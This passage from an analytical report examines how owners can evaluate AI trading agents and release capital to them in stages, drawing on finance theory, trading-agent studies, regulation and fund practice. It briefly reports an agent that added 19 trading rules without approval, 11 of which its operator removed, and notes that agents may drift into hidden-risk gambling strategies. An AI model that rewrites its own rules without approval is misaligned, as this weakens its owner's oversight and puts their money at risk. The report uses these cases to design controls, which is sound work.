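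An AI agent has no career to protect, so the model does not apply directly. But an owner can recreate the incentive by putting the gate in the agent's prompt, for example by telling it that it will get more capital after a 10 percent gain. Leaving the target out of the prompt solves this problem, but running many agents and funding those that pass still favors the ones that gamble.

### Losses that have not happened yet

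*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) contains the theorem behind the 91 percent in the last row of the table. A manager without skill can produce any series of excess returns (returns above a benchmark such as government bonds) with a probability of at least 1 divided by the factor by which those returns compound. If the attempt fails, the fund loses everything. For an excess return of 10 percent a year, the probability is at least 1/1.1, or 91 percent, over one year, 1/1.1³, or 75 percent, over three years, and 39 percent over ten years.

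The method uses options that pay $1 if a share index falls below a set level and nothing otherwise. Suppose a fund has $1,000, and each option sells for 9.09 cents because traders put the chance of such a fall at about 9 percent. The manager sells 1,100 options for $100, which brings the fund to $1,100, exactly enough to pay all the buyers. The fund gains 10 percent if the index stays above the level, but the buyers take the whole $1,100 if it falls below. Once the options expire, the manager can leave any remaining money in bonds until the next year.

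This fund has steady profits, no drawdown and a very high Sharpe ratio until the fall. The skew and kurtosis terms in the track record formula do not help, because an owner must estimate them from past returns, which do not yet include the resulting loss. Foster and colleagues built an artificial fund of this type and showed that the t-test, a standard test for whether an average differs from zero, gives investors false confidence in it.

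A trading agent can end up with the same kind of risk without selling options. For example, an agent might trade at five times leverage, close every position after a 1 percent rise and never use a stop. Under the liquidation rule from the first section, its position is liquidated if the price falls 15.8 percent. If prices have no trend, each trade has a 15.8/16.8, or 94 percent, chance of succeeding. A success adds 5 percent to the account and a failure takes 79 percent. The agent has a 54 percent chance of winning ten times in a row, which would leave the account up 63 percent even though the expected profit on each trade was zero before fees.

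The agent does not need to intend any deception. Foster and Young point out that investors lose the same amount whether a human manager is a con artist or merely mistakes his luck for skill. A mandate to earn a steady return every week could push an agent toward such trades, and so could keeping only the agents with the smoothest records.

One test works even when an agent's trades carry hidden risks. If an agent has no skill, $1 under its control has an expected final value of at most $1 after adjusting for the market. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it grows to $20 or more is at most 1 in 20, no matter how the agent trades. An owner who knows nothing about the trades could therefore require the adjusted account to grow twentyfold for 95 percent confidence. If the adjusted account grows 10 percent a year, that takes about 31 years. Foster and colleagues shorten the wait by calculating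 what the same returns would have earned with leverage, minus the cost of insuring against ruin. That insurance would be expensive for a fund whose returns depend on there being no crash.

An AI agent's owner can judge it much better by looking at its positions than by relying on its returns alone. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* states that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using only their returns, and that investors also need to see positions and strategies. Hedge funds often refuse to show these, but an agent's owner can read its positions from the exchange every minute and calculate what the account would lose if, say, every holding fell 20 percent overnight. If the account would lose most of its value, the owner should disregard a smooth record, however long.

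A good record is harder to trust when somebody else runs the agent for a share of the profits. Foster and Young calculate that a manager without skill who fakes an excess return of 10 percent a year on a $100 million fund can expect over $40 million in fees within ten years, compared with over $80 million for a skilled manager. Paying the bonus only at the end, or only on new highs, does not remove the incentive to fake returns. An owner who cannot see such an agent's positions has little reason to trust its record.

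### Changes to the model, the prompt, the market or the account

These calculations all assume that the process behind the returns stays the same. López de Prado states this as a condition of the formula, and AI agents rarely meet it. The DX Research Group replaced its Qwen model with a newer one between its February and June systems. At that pace, no agent would run on the same model for 173 trading days, let alone 684.

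The earlier tests with the fee sentence and the cash instruction suggest that a prompt change can matter as much as a new model. The owner should therefore keep a separate record for each combination of model version, prompt, settings and tools. If the developer offers a fixed version of the model, the owner should use it, because an unannounced update would mix results from two versions in one record.

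The old record still has some value after a change. Suppose it covers T years, and the owner thinks the change may have moved the agent's true annual Sharpe ratio up or down, with a standard deviation of s. The old record is then worth about as much as a new one of this length, in years:

1 / (1/T + s²)

For a small edit, s might be 0.5, and two years of history would count as 16 months. For a new model, s might be 1, and the same two years would count as eight months. Even a century of history would then count as less than one year. These values of s are guesses, since nobody has published how much a model change typically moves an agent's Sharpe ratio, but the calculation lets an owner give the old record partial weight instead of keeping or discarding all of it.

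A change in the market can do similar damage even if the owner changes nothing. Barton and colleagues warn that a builder who keeps whatever did well early on ends up with agents suited to the conditions of those weeks. The builder also rejects strategies designed for rare events, because those events have not yet occurred. An agent that bought recent winners through a six-month rally has no record in a falling market. The owner can split the record into rising, falling and calm periods, and count each day as evidence only about that kind of market.

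Trading with more money can also worsen the prices an agent gets. The real-money positions in DXAP, at most $2,000, were small enough for an agent to trade near the displayed price. An order for $200,000 in a minor coin would move the price against the agent. Bernhardt and Nosal cite this effect as one reason why successful funds tend to earn less after investors give them more money. For an agent trading large American stocks, the step from $1,000 to $10,000 should make almost no difference, but in thinly traded markets a record at one size is weak evidence of how the agent will perform at the next.

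### What can replace years of waiting

An agent's profitability takes a long time to measure because it is hard to separate from market movements. Evidence that doesn't depend on those movements can be collected much sooner, but most of it is about how the agent behaves, not whether it will make money.

An agent's choices are the quickest to measure. Barton and colleagues note that a tendency to pick certain coins, such as those on the movers list, can be detected within a day, while profits take weeks to assess. An owner can also check whether an agent takes smaller positions in volatile assets, follows changes to its mandate immediately or trades more after losses. Each check needs only enough decisions to show a pattern, and a clear failure justifies withholding more money even if the account is in profit.

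Paired comparisons can measure the effect of one change on results. In DXAP, the group compared each position's result under the agent's own exit with its result under an automatic stop and target. The market moved identically in both cases, so its movements largely cancelled out, and the benefit of the automatic exit was clear after less than seven weeks of data. An owner can compare two prompts similarly by giving both the same situations at the same moments.

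To test the agent's judgment, an owner can compare it with copies that trade at the same times, with the same position sizes and holding periods, but choose the asset or direction at random. If the agent beats 950 of 1,000 copies, its choices were better than chance at the 5 percent level, after removing the effects of leverage and trading frequency. Even with this test, trades from the same few days count as only a few days of evidence.

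Replaying recorded situations, as the DX Research Group did to compare models, is also useful after a model change. A replay can show within hours that a new model takes larger positions or ignores a limit, and the owner can add crashes and false news that the agent never faced in live trading. Barton and colleagues acknowledge that a replay cannot show that the agent will be profitable.

An explanation of the profits is harder to obtain but more valuable. If an agent attributes its profits to reacting to earnings reports within a minute, its gains should come from the hours after those reports and disappear when the owner delays its orders by a day. If the gains remain after the delay, the explanation is wrong. The owner should run this test on the fills at the exchange. Barton and colleagues do not accept agents' written reasoning or reported profits as evidence for promoting any change.

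Good behavioral evidence doesn't make a six-month Sharpe ratio of 1 convincing. An owner with that evidence and a short profitable record knows roughly how much the agent could lose, but not whether it will earn anything. Knowing the possible loss may justify a somewhat larger deposit if the owner can afford to lose the whole increase.

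## How can capital be released in stages?

An owner can start with tests that risk no money, then give the agent a sum small enough to lose, and add more only when the agent meets conditions set in advance. This limits the loss from a bad agent while there is little evidence about it. The conditions need to be chosen carefully, because under a plausible set of them, an agent with no skill can have its allocation raised from $1,000 to $100,000 in about ten weeks.

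### From replay to a ceiling

A full sequence has five stages.

| Stage | What it can test for the first time | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded situations | Whether the agent follows its mandate, even in crashes it has never traded through | How the agent copes with the results of its own earlier orders |
| Paper trading | Memory, schedules, data feeds and the broker connection over weeks of continuous running | Real fills, and the owner's behavior with money at stake |
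| Live pilot, for example with $1,000 | Fees, fills, rejected orders and security | The effect of larger orders on prices |
| Stepwise increases | How trading costs grow with order size | Market conditions that have not occurred yet |
| Ceiling | Whether results last at a constant size | Any larger size |

The DX Research Group went through several of these stages before DX Terminal Pro opened. It first ran a simulation in which 36,651 agents traded a currency with no real value. It then compared prompts in replay and ran test markets with about 2,000 agents at a time. In the live run, it kept the model, the prompt and the order checks unchanged. But Barton and colleagues don't describe increasing the capital in steps. Owners chose their own deposits, and no rule tied deposit size to an agent's results.

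Paper trading is mainly useful for finding faults in the harness. *FinRL-X* (2026) describes a trading system that ran on a paper account from October 2025 to March 2026 to check that the portfolio it calculated reached the broker unchanged. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that traded American shares and options in a paper account. All four of its live strategies were once in draft status for days, so their stop-losses were inactive, but every screen showed the strategies as normal. Another time, the broker's reply contained no order number, and the harness recorded orders that did not exist. The operator found both faults by hand, and neither would have appeared in a backtest.

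A live pilot adds real fills, which let the owner measure trading costs. For each order, the owner records the price in the agent's prompt and the fill price. If the difference has a standard deviation of 10 basis points, the average over 100 independent orders has a standard error of 1 basis point, so a month of trading can give a good estimate of costs. The pilot also shows how the owner behaves when real money is at risk. Zhang points out that the operator of a paper account risks only attention and pride, and that someone with real money at stake might watch more closely or interfere too much.

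Faults can still occur after an agent passes the paper-trading stage. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) describe four agents built by their company, Hygentra. The agents made simulated trades from February 12 to July 20, 2026, then placed 483 real orders on Hyperliquid by August 27. While the company moved its infrastructure, a configuration flag switched off the harness's stop-losses and profit targets from August 13 to 25, which was 13 of the 38 days in the live period.

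Increasing an agent's capital in steps gives the first chance to measure how much its own orders move the price. A common rule of thumb estimates the cost of this price impact as the asset's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily trading volume. Suppose a coin moves 5 percent on a typical day and has a daily trading volume of $10 million, and an agent earns 0.4 percent per trade before this cost. The table counts the cost twice, once for buying and once for selling.

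| Order | Cost of moving the price | Profit per trade |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.10% | $3 |
| $5,000 | 0.22% | $9 |
| $25,000 | 0.50% | −$25 |
| $100,000 | 1.00% | −$600 |

With the same choices, the agent makes money at $5,000 and loses it at $25,000. Under this rule, dollar profit peaks when the cost takes two thirds of the edge, which here means an order of about $7,100. Larger orders earn less in total, so the owner should set the ceiling at that size. For a large American stock, the ceiling would be far larger than any retail account. To measure the effect directly, the owner can randomly assign orders to the old or new size and compare the fills.

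### Four kinds of gate condition

A gate can test returns, the risk taken to earn them, obedience to the mandate, and operational reliability.

| Kind of condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Returns | After costs and the market's contribution, the account has gained enough to make luck an unlikely explanation |
| Risk taken | If every holding fell 20 percent overnight, the account would lose no more than 10 percent |
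| Obedience to the mandate | The agent never held more than five positions or traded an asset outside its list |
| Operational reliability | Every position had its protective order, and the harness's records matched the broker's every day |

The agent should have to meet all four. If the owner combines them into a single score, a high return can make up for a broken limit, and the agents with the highest returns may be the ones that broke it.

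Naja and colleagues publish thresholds for obedience. At least 95 percent of an agent's total losses must fall within the stops it declared when it opened its positions. After losing, the agent may not set wider stops or trade noticeably more often, and it may never hold more than five positions at once. Their four agents kept 97.5 percent of losses within the declared stops, and 23 of 24 runs stayed within the position limit.

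All four agents followed their rules closely, but not all were profitable. Their average result per trade ranged from a gain of 0.836 percent to a loss of 0.043 percent, and the losing agent made more than half of the trades. Naja and colleagues therefore call discipline an entry test for agents, not the only test. They also have a commercial interest in showing that their agents are disciplined. Because Hygentra's software carried out the stops, the 97.5 percent reflects that software as much as the models. An owner who funds a model and this software together can accept this, but the same model may follow its rules less closely in another harness.

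It takes many positions to establish that an agent is reliable. If an agent opens n positions without a fault, the owner can be 95 percent confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean positions, the rate could still be 1 percent. Faults also tend to cluster, as in Hygentra's 13 days without stops, so 300 clean positions from one quiet week are weaker evidence than 300 spread over three months.

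The owner also has to define carefully what counts as a fault. DX Terminal Pro reported that 99.9 percent of valid transactions settled, a figure that excludes every order the harness rejected. Rejected orders do no harm, but a growing number of them may mean the model has started to misread its mandate.

### A worked sequence from $1,000 to $100,000

Suppose an owner uses steps of $1,000, $5,000, $25,000 and $100,000. An agent moves up as soon as it gains 10 percent at its current step, and it is removed if it loses 5 percent first. An agent with no skill and no trading costs reaches the next step one time in three.

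| Step | Agents without skill that reach it, of 1,000 | Gain if the agent passes | Loss if it fails | Agent's total result if it fails here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 | $100 | $50 | −$50 |
| $5,000 | 333 | $500 | $250 | −$150 |
| $25,000 | 111 | $2,500 | $1,250 | −$650 |
| $100,000 | 37 | no further gate | $5,000 | −$1,900 |

About 37 agents reach the last step by luck alone, each after three successes in a row. Together they control $3.7 million, compared with $1 million for all 1,000 agents at the start. If one of them then loses 5 percent, it loses more than it earned at all the earlier steps combined.

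The gates filter out some bad agents. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 agents have a true Sharpe ratio of 2, the rest have no edge, and each account typically moves 2 percent a day. About 8 of the good agents and 35 of the others reach the last step, $100,000. The share of good agents rises from 5 to 19 percent, but most agents at that step still have no edge.

The table also assumes that no agent loses more than 5 percent. A stop-loss can't guarantee this, because it can only sell at a price someone is willing to pay. Suppose an agent with $100,000 uses five times leverage to hold $500,000 of shares, and the shares open 4 percent lower after bad news overnight. The price skips the levels in between, so the stop-loss sells at the lower price. The account loses $20,000, or 20 percent, which is four times the assumed maximum and more than six times what the agent earned at the earlier steps.

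To keep such a gap within the loss limit, the owner has to limit the size of the position as well:

Largest leverage = loss limit ÷ largest plausible gap

The maximum leverage is the loss limit divided by the largest price gap the owner thinks plausible. With a 5 percent limit and a 4 percent gap, the maximum is 1.25. For a coin that could drop 20 percent before the stop-loss order fills, it is 0.25, or a $25,000 position in a $100,000 account. A gap larger than the owner thought plausible can still cause a loss above the limit.

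### Minimum time and step size

An agent without skill can pass these gates quickly by luck. If its account moves 2 percent a day, an unskilled agent that passes takes about 17 trading days per gate, or ten weeks for all three. To prevent such quick passes, the owner can require at least 60 trading days at each step. An agent must then be up at least 10 percent on day 60 and never have lost 5 percent of its deposit.

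| Rule at each of the three gates | Agents without skill at the last step, of 950 | Good agents at the last step, of 50 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves up as soon as it gains 10% | 35 | 8 | About 10 weeks |
| Moves up only if it has gained 10% after 60 trading days | 4 | 4 | About 8½ months |

The minimum time raises the share of good agents at the last step from a fifth to a half. It also excludes half of the good agents, because they happened to be below 10 percent on the day they were assessed or had already hit the loss limit.

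Faults and bad decisions also take time to surface. For five weeks, Zhang's agent could revise its own trading rules without approval, and it added 19. The operator removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days and in one case after 17 days. A removal doesn't prove that the rule was bad, but an owner who gave an agent more capital after a week would often do so before noticing a change they would want to undo.

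The agent should also trade through different market conditions at each step. In Naja and colleagues' record, only 34 of 208 days had high volatility. The owner could therefore require, say, ten volatile days at each step as well as 60 days in total.

Some professionals would wait much longer. In Globes' *הוא השקיע עם קלוד, עקף את S&P 500, סחף עשרות מיליונים*, Hedva Ber, deputy chief executive of the broker eToro, says that judging a portfolio takes at least three to five years that include both rising and falling markets. She was commenting on the Claude Portfolio, an experiment in which a finance researcher picked investments with help from Claude. It gained about 19 percent in five months, compared with 12.2 percent for the S&P 500, and by then its followers had invested $27 million, according to the researcher's account on X. Followers who copy a portfolio set their own deposits, so no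 gate slowed the flow of money.

The more capital grows from one step to the next, the more of the earlier profit a failure wipes out. With a 10 percent profit target and a 5 percent loss limit, the profit from one step covers a failure at the next if the capital no more than doubles. In the sequence above, capital grows fivefold twice, and a failure after either increase costs two and a half times the profit from the previous step.

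Going from $1,000 to $100,000 by doubling takes seven increases, or about 20 months with 60 trading days at each step. To save time, an owner might reasonably take larger steps while the sums are small, since a failure at $5,000 costs only $250, and switch to doubling once a failure would cost a significant amount.

### Kelly sizing

The amounts in the worked sequence are just round numbers. An owner can calculate a position size with Kelly sizing, which divides the expected excess return by the variance of returns to find the position that makes capital grow fastest in the long run. If the owner expects an excess return of 5 percent a year with 20 percent volatility, the result is 0.05 / 0.20² = 1.25, or a position worth 1.25 times the owner's capital.

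The formula balances returns against the damage that swings do to a growing account. An account that gains 20 percent and then loses 20 percent ends at 96 percent of its starting value, although its average return was zero. If f is the position as a multiple of capital, μ the expected excess return and σ the volatility, the account grows faster than cash by about this much a year:

f × μ − f² × σ² / 2

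Doubling the position doubles the first term but quadruples the second. Growth is highest at f = μ/σ².

The formula depends on μ, which nobody knows. The table shows what happens if the owner sizes the position for a μ of 5 percent and the true value is lower.

| True excess return | Growth at 1.25 times capital | Growth at half that position |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +3.1% a year | +2.3% a year |
| 2.5% | 0 | +0.8% a year |
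| 0 | −3.1% a year | −0.8% a year |

With the full Kelly position, the capital shrinks by about 3 percent a year relative to cash if the agent has no edge, and only matches cash if the agent has half the expected edge. Many investors therefore use half the Kelly position, which gives up a quarter of the growth if the estimate is right and reduces the loss to a quarter if there is no edge.

Estimates from short records can be wrong by much more than this. With 20 percent volatility, an agent without an edge has a 16 percent chance of showing an excess return of at least 20 percent in its first year. An owner who used 20 percent as the expected excess return in the formula would take a position of five times capital. The typical account would then lose about 39 percent a year relative to cash.

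The owner can deal with this by scaling the estimate down, more so when the record is short. Suppose the owner assumes, before seeing any results, that agents' true excess returns average zero with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 20 percent volatility, the best estimate after T years is the observed return times T / (T + 16). The table applies this formula to an agent whose observed return stays at 20 percent a year and an owner with $100,000.

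| Length of record | Estimated true excess return | Kelly position |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3% | $7,700 |
| 1 year | 1.2% | $29,000 |
| 4 years | 4.0% | $100,000 |

Sizing the position this way releases capital in stages without gates, because the position grows with the evidence and shrinks when results get worse. The starting assumption is a guess, but an owner who uses the plain Kelly formula is also guessing, and much more optimistically. The formula ignores sudden price gaps and liquidations, so the owner still needs the leverage limit.

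### Demotion

Demotion should be easier to trigger than promotion, because an owner who demotes a good agent loses some profit, while one who keeps funding a broken agent may lose the account.

Several proposals for granting authority to AI agents in general work this way. In *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), an agent gains autonomy over a skill only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded approval, but loses it automatically when quality falls. Weber and Taneja judge promotions on separate blocks of work, so that the same good results cannot count twice, but allow continuous monitoring for demotions. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes five levels of authority, with an agent moving up over several reviews and down after a single verified incident. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), authority can also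 recover when the evidence improves, up to a ceiling set by the owner. Weber and Taneja tested only how well their system maintained the quality of written answers, on 40 to 60 prompts per condition.

Zhang built a demotion rule into a working trading agent. If the account falls too far from its peak, the agent needs approval to change its own strategies, and this restriction lasts until a person resets it. The agent cannot raise its own authority. The account never fell far enough to trigger the rule, so nobody knows how well it works.

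That rule reduces the agent's freedom and leaves its money in place. For other problems, it makes more sense to cut the capital. One possible set of rules for the worked sequence is:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The account loses 5% at its current step | Move down one step |
| The agent tries to exceed a limit in its mandate | Require approval for every order until the owner finds the cause |
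| A position lacks its protective order, or the records do not match the broker's | Block new orders, fix the fault, then restart one step lower |
| The account loses much more than the limit in a price gap | Return to paper trading and recalculate the leverage limit |

To cut an agent's capital from $25,000 to $5,000, the harness may have to sell most of the agent's holdings, and the order checks must allow those sales. In Zhang's system, the limits on order value never block orders that close an option position, because a limit that traps the owner in a losing position is itself dangerous.

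A fixed loss limit also demotes many good agents. The next table gives the chance that an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 ever falls 5 percent below its deposit.

| Typical daily move of the account | Chance of ever losing 5% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 53% |
| 1% | 28% |
| 0.5% | 8% |

An account that moves 2 percent a day can lose 5 percent in an ordinary bad week. The owner can widen the loss limit or make the agent trade smaller positions. Smaller positions are usually better because they also reduce losses from price gaps.

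### Re-testing after a model change

An agent should not automatically keep its capital step when it switches to a new model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a certificate that sets the highest level of autonomy for an agent with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. An owner can likewise treat each capital step as permission for one version of the agent to trade in one market.

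The new version can go through the early stages much faster than the first did. Replay takes hours, and the DX Research Group now repeats its comparison of models whenever a new one comes out. A few weeks of paper trading can then expose faults in the connection between the new model and the harness. If the old version is still available, the owner can keep it at its current step, start the new one a step or two lower, and compare the two in the same market.

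Staged release is harder when agents revise themselves. Zhang's agent made 56 changes to its strategies in five weeks, 32 of them in the paper account and 24 in a second account that mirrored the operator's real holdings. If each change required a new track record, the agent would never complete one. The owner can forbid changes during a step, as the DX Research Group did for 21 days, or treat the agent as one system and judge it by its overall results, as long as it cannot change its own limits. The second option is riskier, because a good record is weak evidence about the next change.

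### How firms stage capital for human traders

Multi-manager hedge funds, which divide their capital among many trading teams, have the strictest well-known demotion rules. According to the finance jobs site eFinancialCareers, the Wall Street Journal reported that managers at Millennium, one of the largest such funds, typically have their capital halved after losing 5 percent and usually lose their jobs after losing another 2.5 percent of the original amount. A manager who started with $1 billion would have about $475 million after losing $50 million and taking the cut. Losing another $25 million, about 5 percent of the reduced capital, would usually cost the manager the job.

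Under this system, 15 to 20 percent of people leave Millennium each year, typically after a loss of more than 7.5 percent, according to Journal figures reported by eFinancialCareers. The firm may also act sooner. Millennium withdrew its money from Pamalican, an outside manager, eight months after Pamalican began trading, according to Hedgeweek's *millennium cancels pamalican commitment*.

The 5 percent limit can work for a portfolio that moves half a percent a day, but it would suit few crypto agents. A hedge fund manager who knows the rule also trades more cautiously for fear of losing the job, while an agent does so only if its prompt or the order checks make it.

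These limits can also force many traders to sell at once. Bloomberg's *bluecrest millennium pods faced quick closure after turmoil* (2024) reports that at least six traders at Millennium, Balyasny and BlueCrest had their positions liquidated or their teams shut in the market turmoil of August 2024. AI agents that share a model may hold the same assets, so a platform that automatically demoted thousands of them could push prices down further. Spreading the sales over several hours would help, but it would leave the accounts exposed for longer.

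Proprietary trading firms that recruit from the public use something closer to the worked sequence. A candidate typically pays a fee, must reach a profit target without breaking a loss limit, and then gets a larger account. Under a scaling plan, the firm increases the account after further profits. The fee discourages repeated attempts, but an AI agent can start again almost for free, so its owner has to limit attempts by rule.

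Numerai, a hedge fund that collects stock predictions from outside data scientists, lets them risk their own money by staking its cryptocurrency on their predictions. The stake grows if the predictions do well, and Numerai destroys part of it if they do badly. Since an AI agent has no money of its own to stake, an owner could ask the company selling it to cover the first losses at each step. This would make it costly to sell an agent with no edge.

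### The EU's controlled-deployment rule

European law already requires investment firms to limit new trading algorithms, under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must set limits under Article 8 on the number of financial instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions, and the number of trading venues. The European Commission says in the regulation's introductory text that these limits should be cautious and that the firm should monitor the algorithm more intensively.

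Before that stage, Article 7 requires a test environment separate from live trading, and Article 5 requires a person designated by senior management to authorize each deployment or substantial update. The firm must also record who made and who approved every material change.

Article 8 of RTS 6 concerns the harm an algorithm could do. It lists the kinds of limits a firm must set, but leaves the amounts to the firm and gives no schedule for raising them. RTS 6 does not require the algorithm to be profitable. An owner can use the same list for a live pilot, for example with five stocks, orders of at most $200, ten orders a day, $1,000 in total and one broker. Raising one limit at a time makes it easier to tell which change caused a problem.

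The regulation applies to investment firms, not to a private person connecting an agent to a brokerage account. It requires new tests after a substantial update, but it was written before there were agents whose behavior could change with one sentence in a prompt. An owner who follows the rule's purpose would treat such a prompt change as a substantial update.

### Abundance and Poesis

Two new American investment firms have put their own money into AI-run strategies before taking clients' money. One of them, Abundance, was founded by Instacart co-founder Apoorva Mehta. It uses thousands of agents to find ideas, pick stocks, size positions and place trades. News India Times' *Hedge Fund Launched By Instacart Co-Founder Has AI Call Shots* reports that AI alone runs some of Abundance's strategies. The firm mostly trades its own capital and plans to accept outside money "at some point".

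Mehta says Abundance has beaten several indexes, but he declined to name them. Without knowing the benchmarks, the risk taken and the dates, an outsider cannot judge whether the firm is ready for clients. Abundance raised $100 million from investors in the company, so its own capital may include a good deal of other people's money.

Poesis has a more definite timetable. The trade site HedgeCo reports in *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis’s AI-Run Equity Strategy* (2026) that the firm's first strategy has traded the founders' money since August 2026 and will open to outside investors in early 2027. The founders are Alex Popa, a former partner at the fund manager Capital Group, and Charles Elkan, who led machine learning at Goldman Sachs. Agents research 80 to 100 large American stocks and propose trades, but Popa's team reviews and approves every one.

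By early 2027, the strategy will have traded for about half a year, but it aims to hold its stocks for about three years, so few of its investments will have been held for the intended period. In October it lost 0.3 percent while the S&P 500 lost almost 1 percent, a difference far too small to suggest skill. The record will also reflect the decisions of both the agents and the people approving their trades, so it could not justify letting the agents trade alone.

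Poesis has tested that too. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that teams of agents ran two strategies for a week without human involvement, and that both strategies stayed within their mandates. A week-long test can reveal only flagrant breaches of a mandate or a broken connection.

Starting with their own capital gives the founders a reason to find faults early and protects clients from the first faults. Other firms plan to skip this stage. In April, Lumenai (2026), a Connecticut investment firm, announced a fund in which AI agents make the decisions, and planned to start it about five weeks later with no operating history. Neither Abundance nor Poesis has published conditions that its agents must meet before clients can invest. If the founders simply choose the date, outsiders cannot check whether the agents have met any condition for taking client money.

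### No controlled test so far

There appears to be no published controlled test of staged release for AI agents. Zhang's study comes closest. It compares two and a half weeks in which a person had to approve the agent's changes to its own strategies with five weeks in which most changes needed no approval. But the markets differed between the two periods, one author was the only operator, and the study varied the agent's freedom, not its capital. Zhang therefore does not claim that either arrangement was safer.

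A proper test would assign agents at random to three groups. Each agent in the first group would receive $5,000 immediately. Each agent in the second would start with $1,000 and have to pass a gate to get the other $4,000. Agents in the third would also start with $1,000, but would receive the rest on the same dates as agents in the second group, regardless of their own results.

The third group is necessary because most agents in public tests have lost money. Any rule that keeps money away from losing agents for a while will reduce losses, even if its gates select agents no better than chance. If the agents that passed a gate earned no more per dollar than agents promoted regardless of their results, the gates would only have delayed the losses.

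## Who should be able to release, freeze and withdraw the money?

The agent should be able to trade with the money and do nothing else with it. The owner should decide when the agent gets more capital or looser limits. In a firm, that decision should belong to someone whose pay does not depend on the agent's profits. A mistaken freeze usually costs little, so several people and a program should each be able to freeze the agent without anyone else's approval. Withdrawals should require the owner's own login and go only to an account the owner approved in advance.

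### Five powers

Control over an agent's money consists of five powers: placing trades, changing the limits on those trades, adding capital, freezing the agent and withdrawing money. The table shows who held each power in the memecoin system DX Terminal Pro and who holds it in Robinhood's agent accounts.

| Power | DX Terminal Pro | Robinhood |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Only the agent | The agent, with the customer's approval if that setting is on |
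| Changing limits | The owner, within ranges fixed in the vault's code | The customer, within Robinhood's own order checks |
| Adding capital | The owner | The customer |
| Freezing | The owner, with a pause control | The customer, by disconnecting the agent |
| Withdrawing | The owner, but only ether not invested in coins | The customer |

In DX Terminal Pro, the vault's code enforced this division. Barton and colleagues explain that the agent's side could call only the function that swaps coins. It could not withdraw funds, change settings or strategies, or transfer ownership, so any such instruction from the model would have failed.

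The owners also gave up the ability to choose individual trades. An owner who wanted to sell one coin had to rewrite the strategy and wait about five minutes for the agent's next run, and even then the agent might not sell. The alternative was an emergency control that liquidated the holdings.

Robinhood also separates the power to trade from the power to withdraw money. The tools it listed for outside agents in the first version include ones for placing and cancelling orders, but none for transferring money out. For in-app agents, approvals are on by default, according to Robinhood's product page *Put institutional power to work*.

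An owner should test an approval setting before relying on it. Robinhood's employees tried the in-app agent with real money before its release, under the company's *AI Agent Agreement*. The company warned them that the approval setting was unfinished and might not work. A simple test is to ask the agent to buy $1 of a share and check that the order waits for approval.

### How the powers overlap

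Someone who can change the agent's limits can often release capital without making a deposit. If the leverage limit on a $1,000 account rises from one to five, the agent can hold a $5,000 position, and the owner can lose more. A margin account, which lets the agent trade with money borrowed from the broker, has the same effect. Whoever approves deposits should also have to approve borrowing and any increase in leverage or order size.

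A thief can also steal from an account through an agent that can trade but not withdraw. After taking over the agent, the thief can offer a thinly traded coin at an inflated price and have the agent buy it. The thief receives the overpayment without making a withdrawal.

A slippage limit caps how much worse than the expected price a trade may be. It reduces the loss on each trade but doesn't cap the total. With a 5 percent limit, twenty trades of the whole balance, each losing 5 percent, would leave 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, of the money. DX Terminal Pro let owners set the limit from 0.1 to 50 percent. At 50 percent, two such trades could lose three quarters of the money in a vault. Agents there could trade only 12 approved coins, which made it harder to cause such losses deliberately, but an owner also needs a limit on the total loss per day.

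### Who should release capital?

| Candidate | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Knows how much they can afford to lose | May skip the gate after a good month |
| Independent risk officer | Does not profit if the agent gets more money | Too expensive for small accounts |
| Committee | One person's mistake or stolen key is not enough | Slow |
| Broker | Can enforce a limit on the owner and the agent | Earns money from trading |
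| Fixed code | Applies the same conditions every time | Cannot notice that a condition is badly designed |
| Agent | Is always available | Would judge its own results |

For a typical Robinhood agent account, which holds less than $2,000, the owner is the only realistic person to release, freeze and withdraw the money. The main danger is that after a good month, the owner may think the conditions for releasing more money are unnecessary. The owner can guard against this by writing down those conditions and the next amount before each stage begins, and by waiting a day between deciding to add money and depositing it.

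In a firm, the people who build an agent should not also control its limits. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion article for investment professionals, describes the risk of "governance drift". This happens when a firm widens an automated system's limits to avoid interruptions and never tightens them again, or uses the system for new purposes because it seems to work. The article's example is Two Sigma, a quantitative investment firm that settled SEC charges for $90 million in January 2025 after one of its researchers modified live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight.

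That case involved a person changing conventional models, not an AI agent acting alone. But an agent's limits are just as easy to change if its developers can edit them. A separate risk officer would prevent this, but a $200,000 salary would cost a $10 million fund 2 percent of its assets each year, compared with 0.02 percent for a $1 billion fund.

A committee can manage the money through a shared vault that requires several signatures. SettleMint, a blockchain software company, documents a vault in which signers propose and confirm transactions. A separate emergency role can pause the vault, and a third role can change the number of confirmations required.

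Suppose three people hold keys, and a thief has a 5 percent chance of stealing each one, independently of the others. If any one key can release money, the chance of a theft is about 14 percent. Requiring two keys lowers it to 0.7 percent. But requiring two people to freeze an agent would be harmful. If each person is unreachable 10 percent of the time, a freeze fails 2.8 percent of the time when it needs two people and 0.1 percent when it needs one. A committee should therefore let any member freeze an agent but require two to give it more money.

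A broker is well placed to enforce limits but has a conflict of interest when deciding whether to raise them. Trading firms pay Robinhood for its customers' orders. The Information notes that agents' orders might earn Robinhood less than ordinary ones if trading firms find them harder to profit from, or more if the agents are predictable. Either way, Robinhood's income depends partly on how much its customers trade. It also does not know how large a loss a particular customer could bear.

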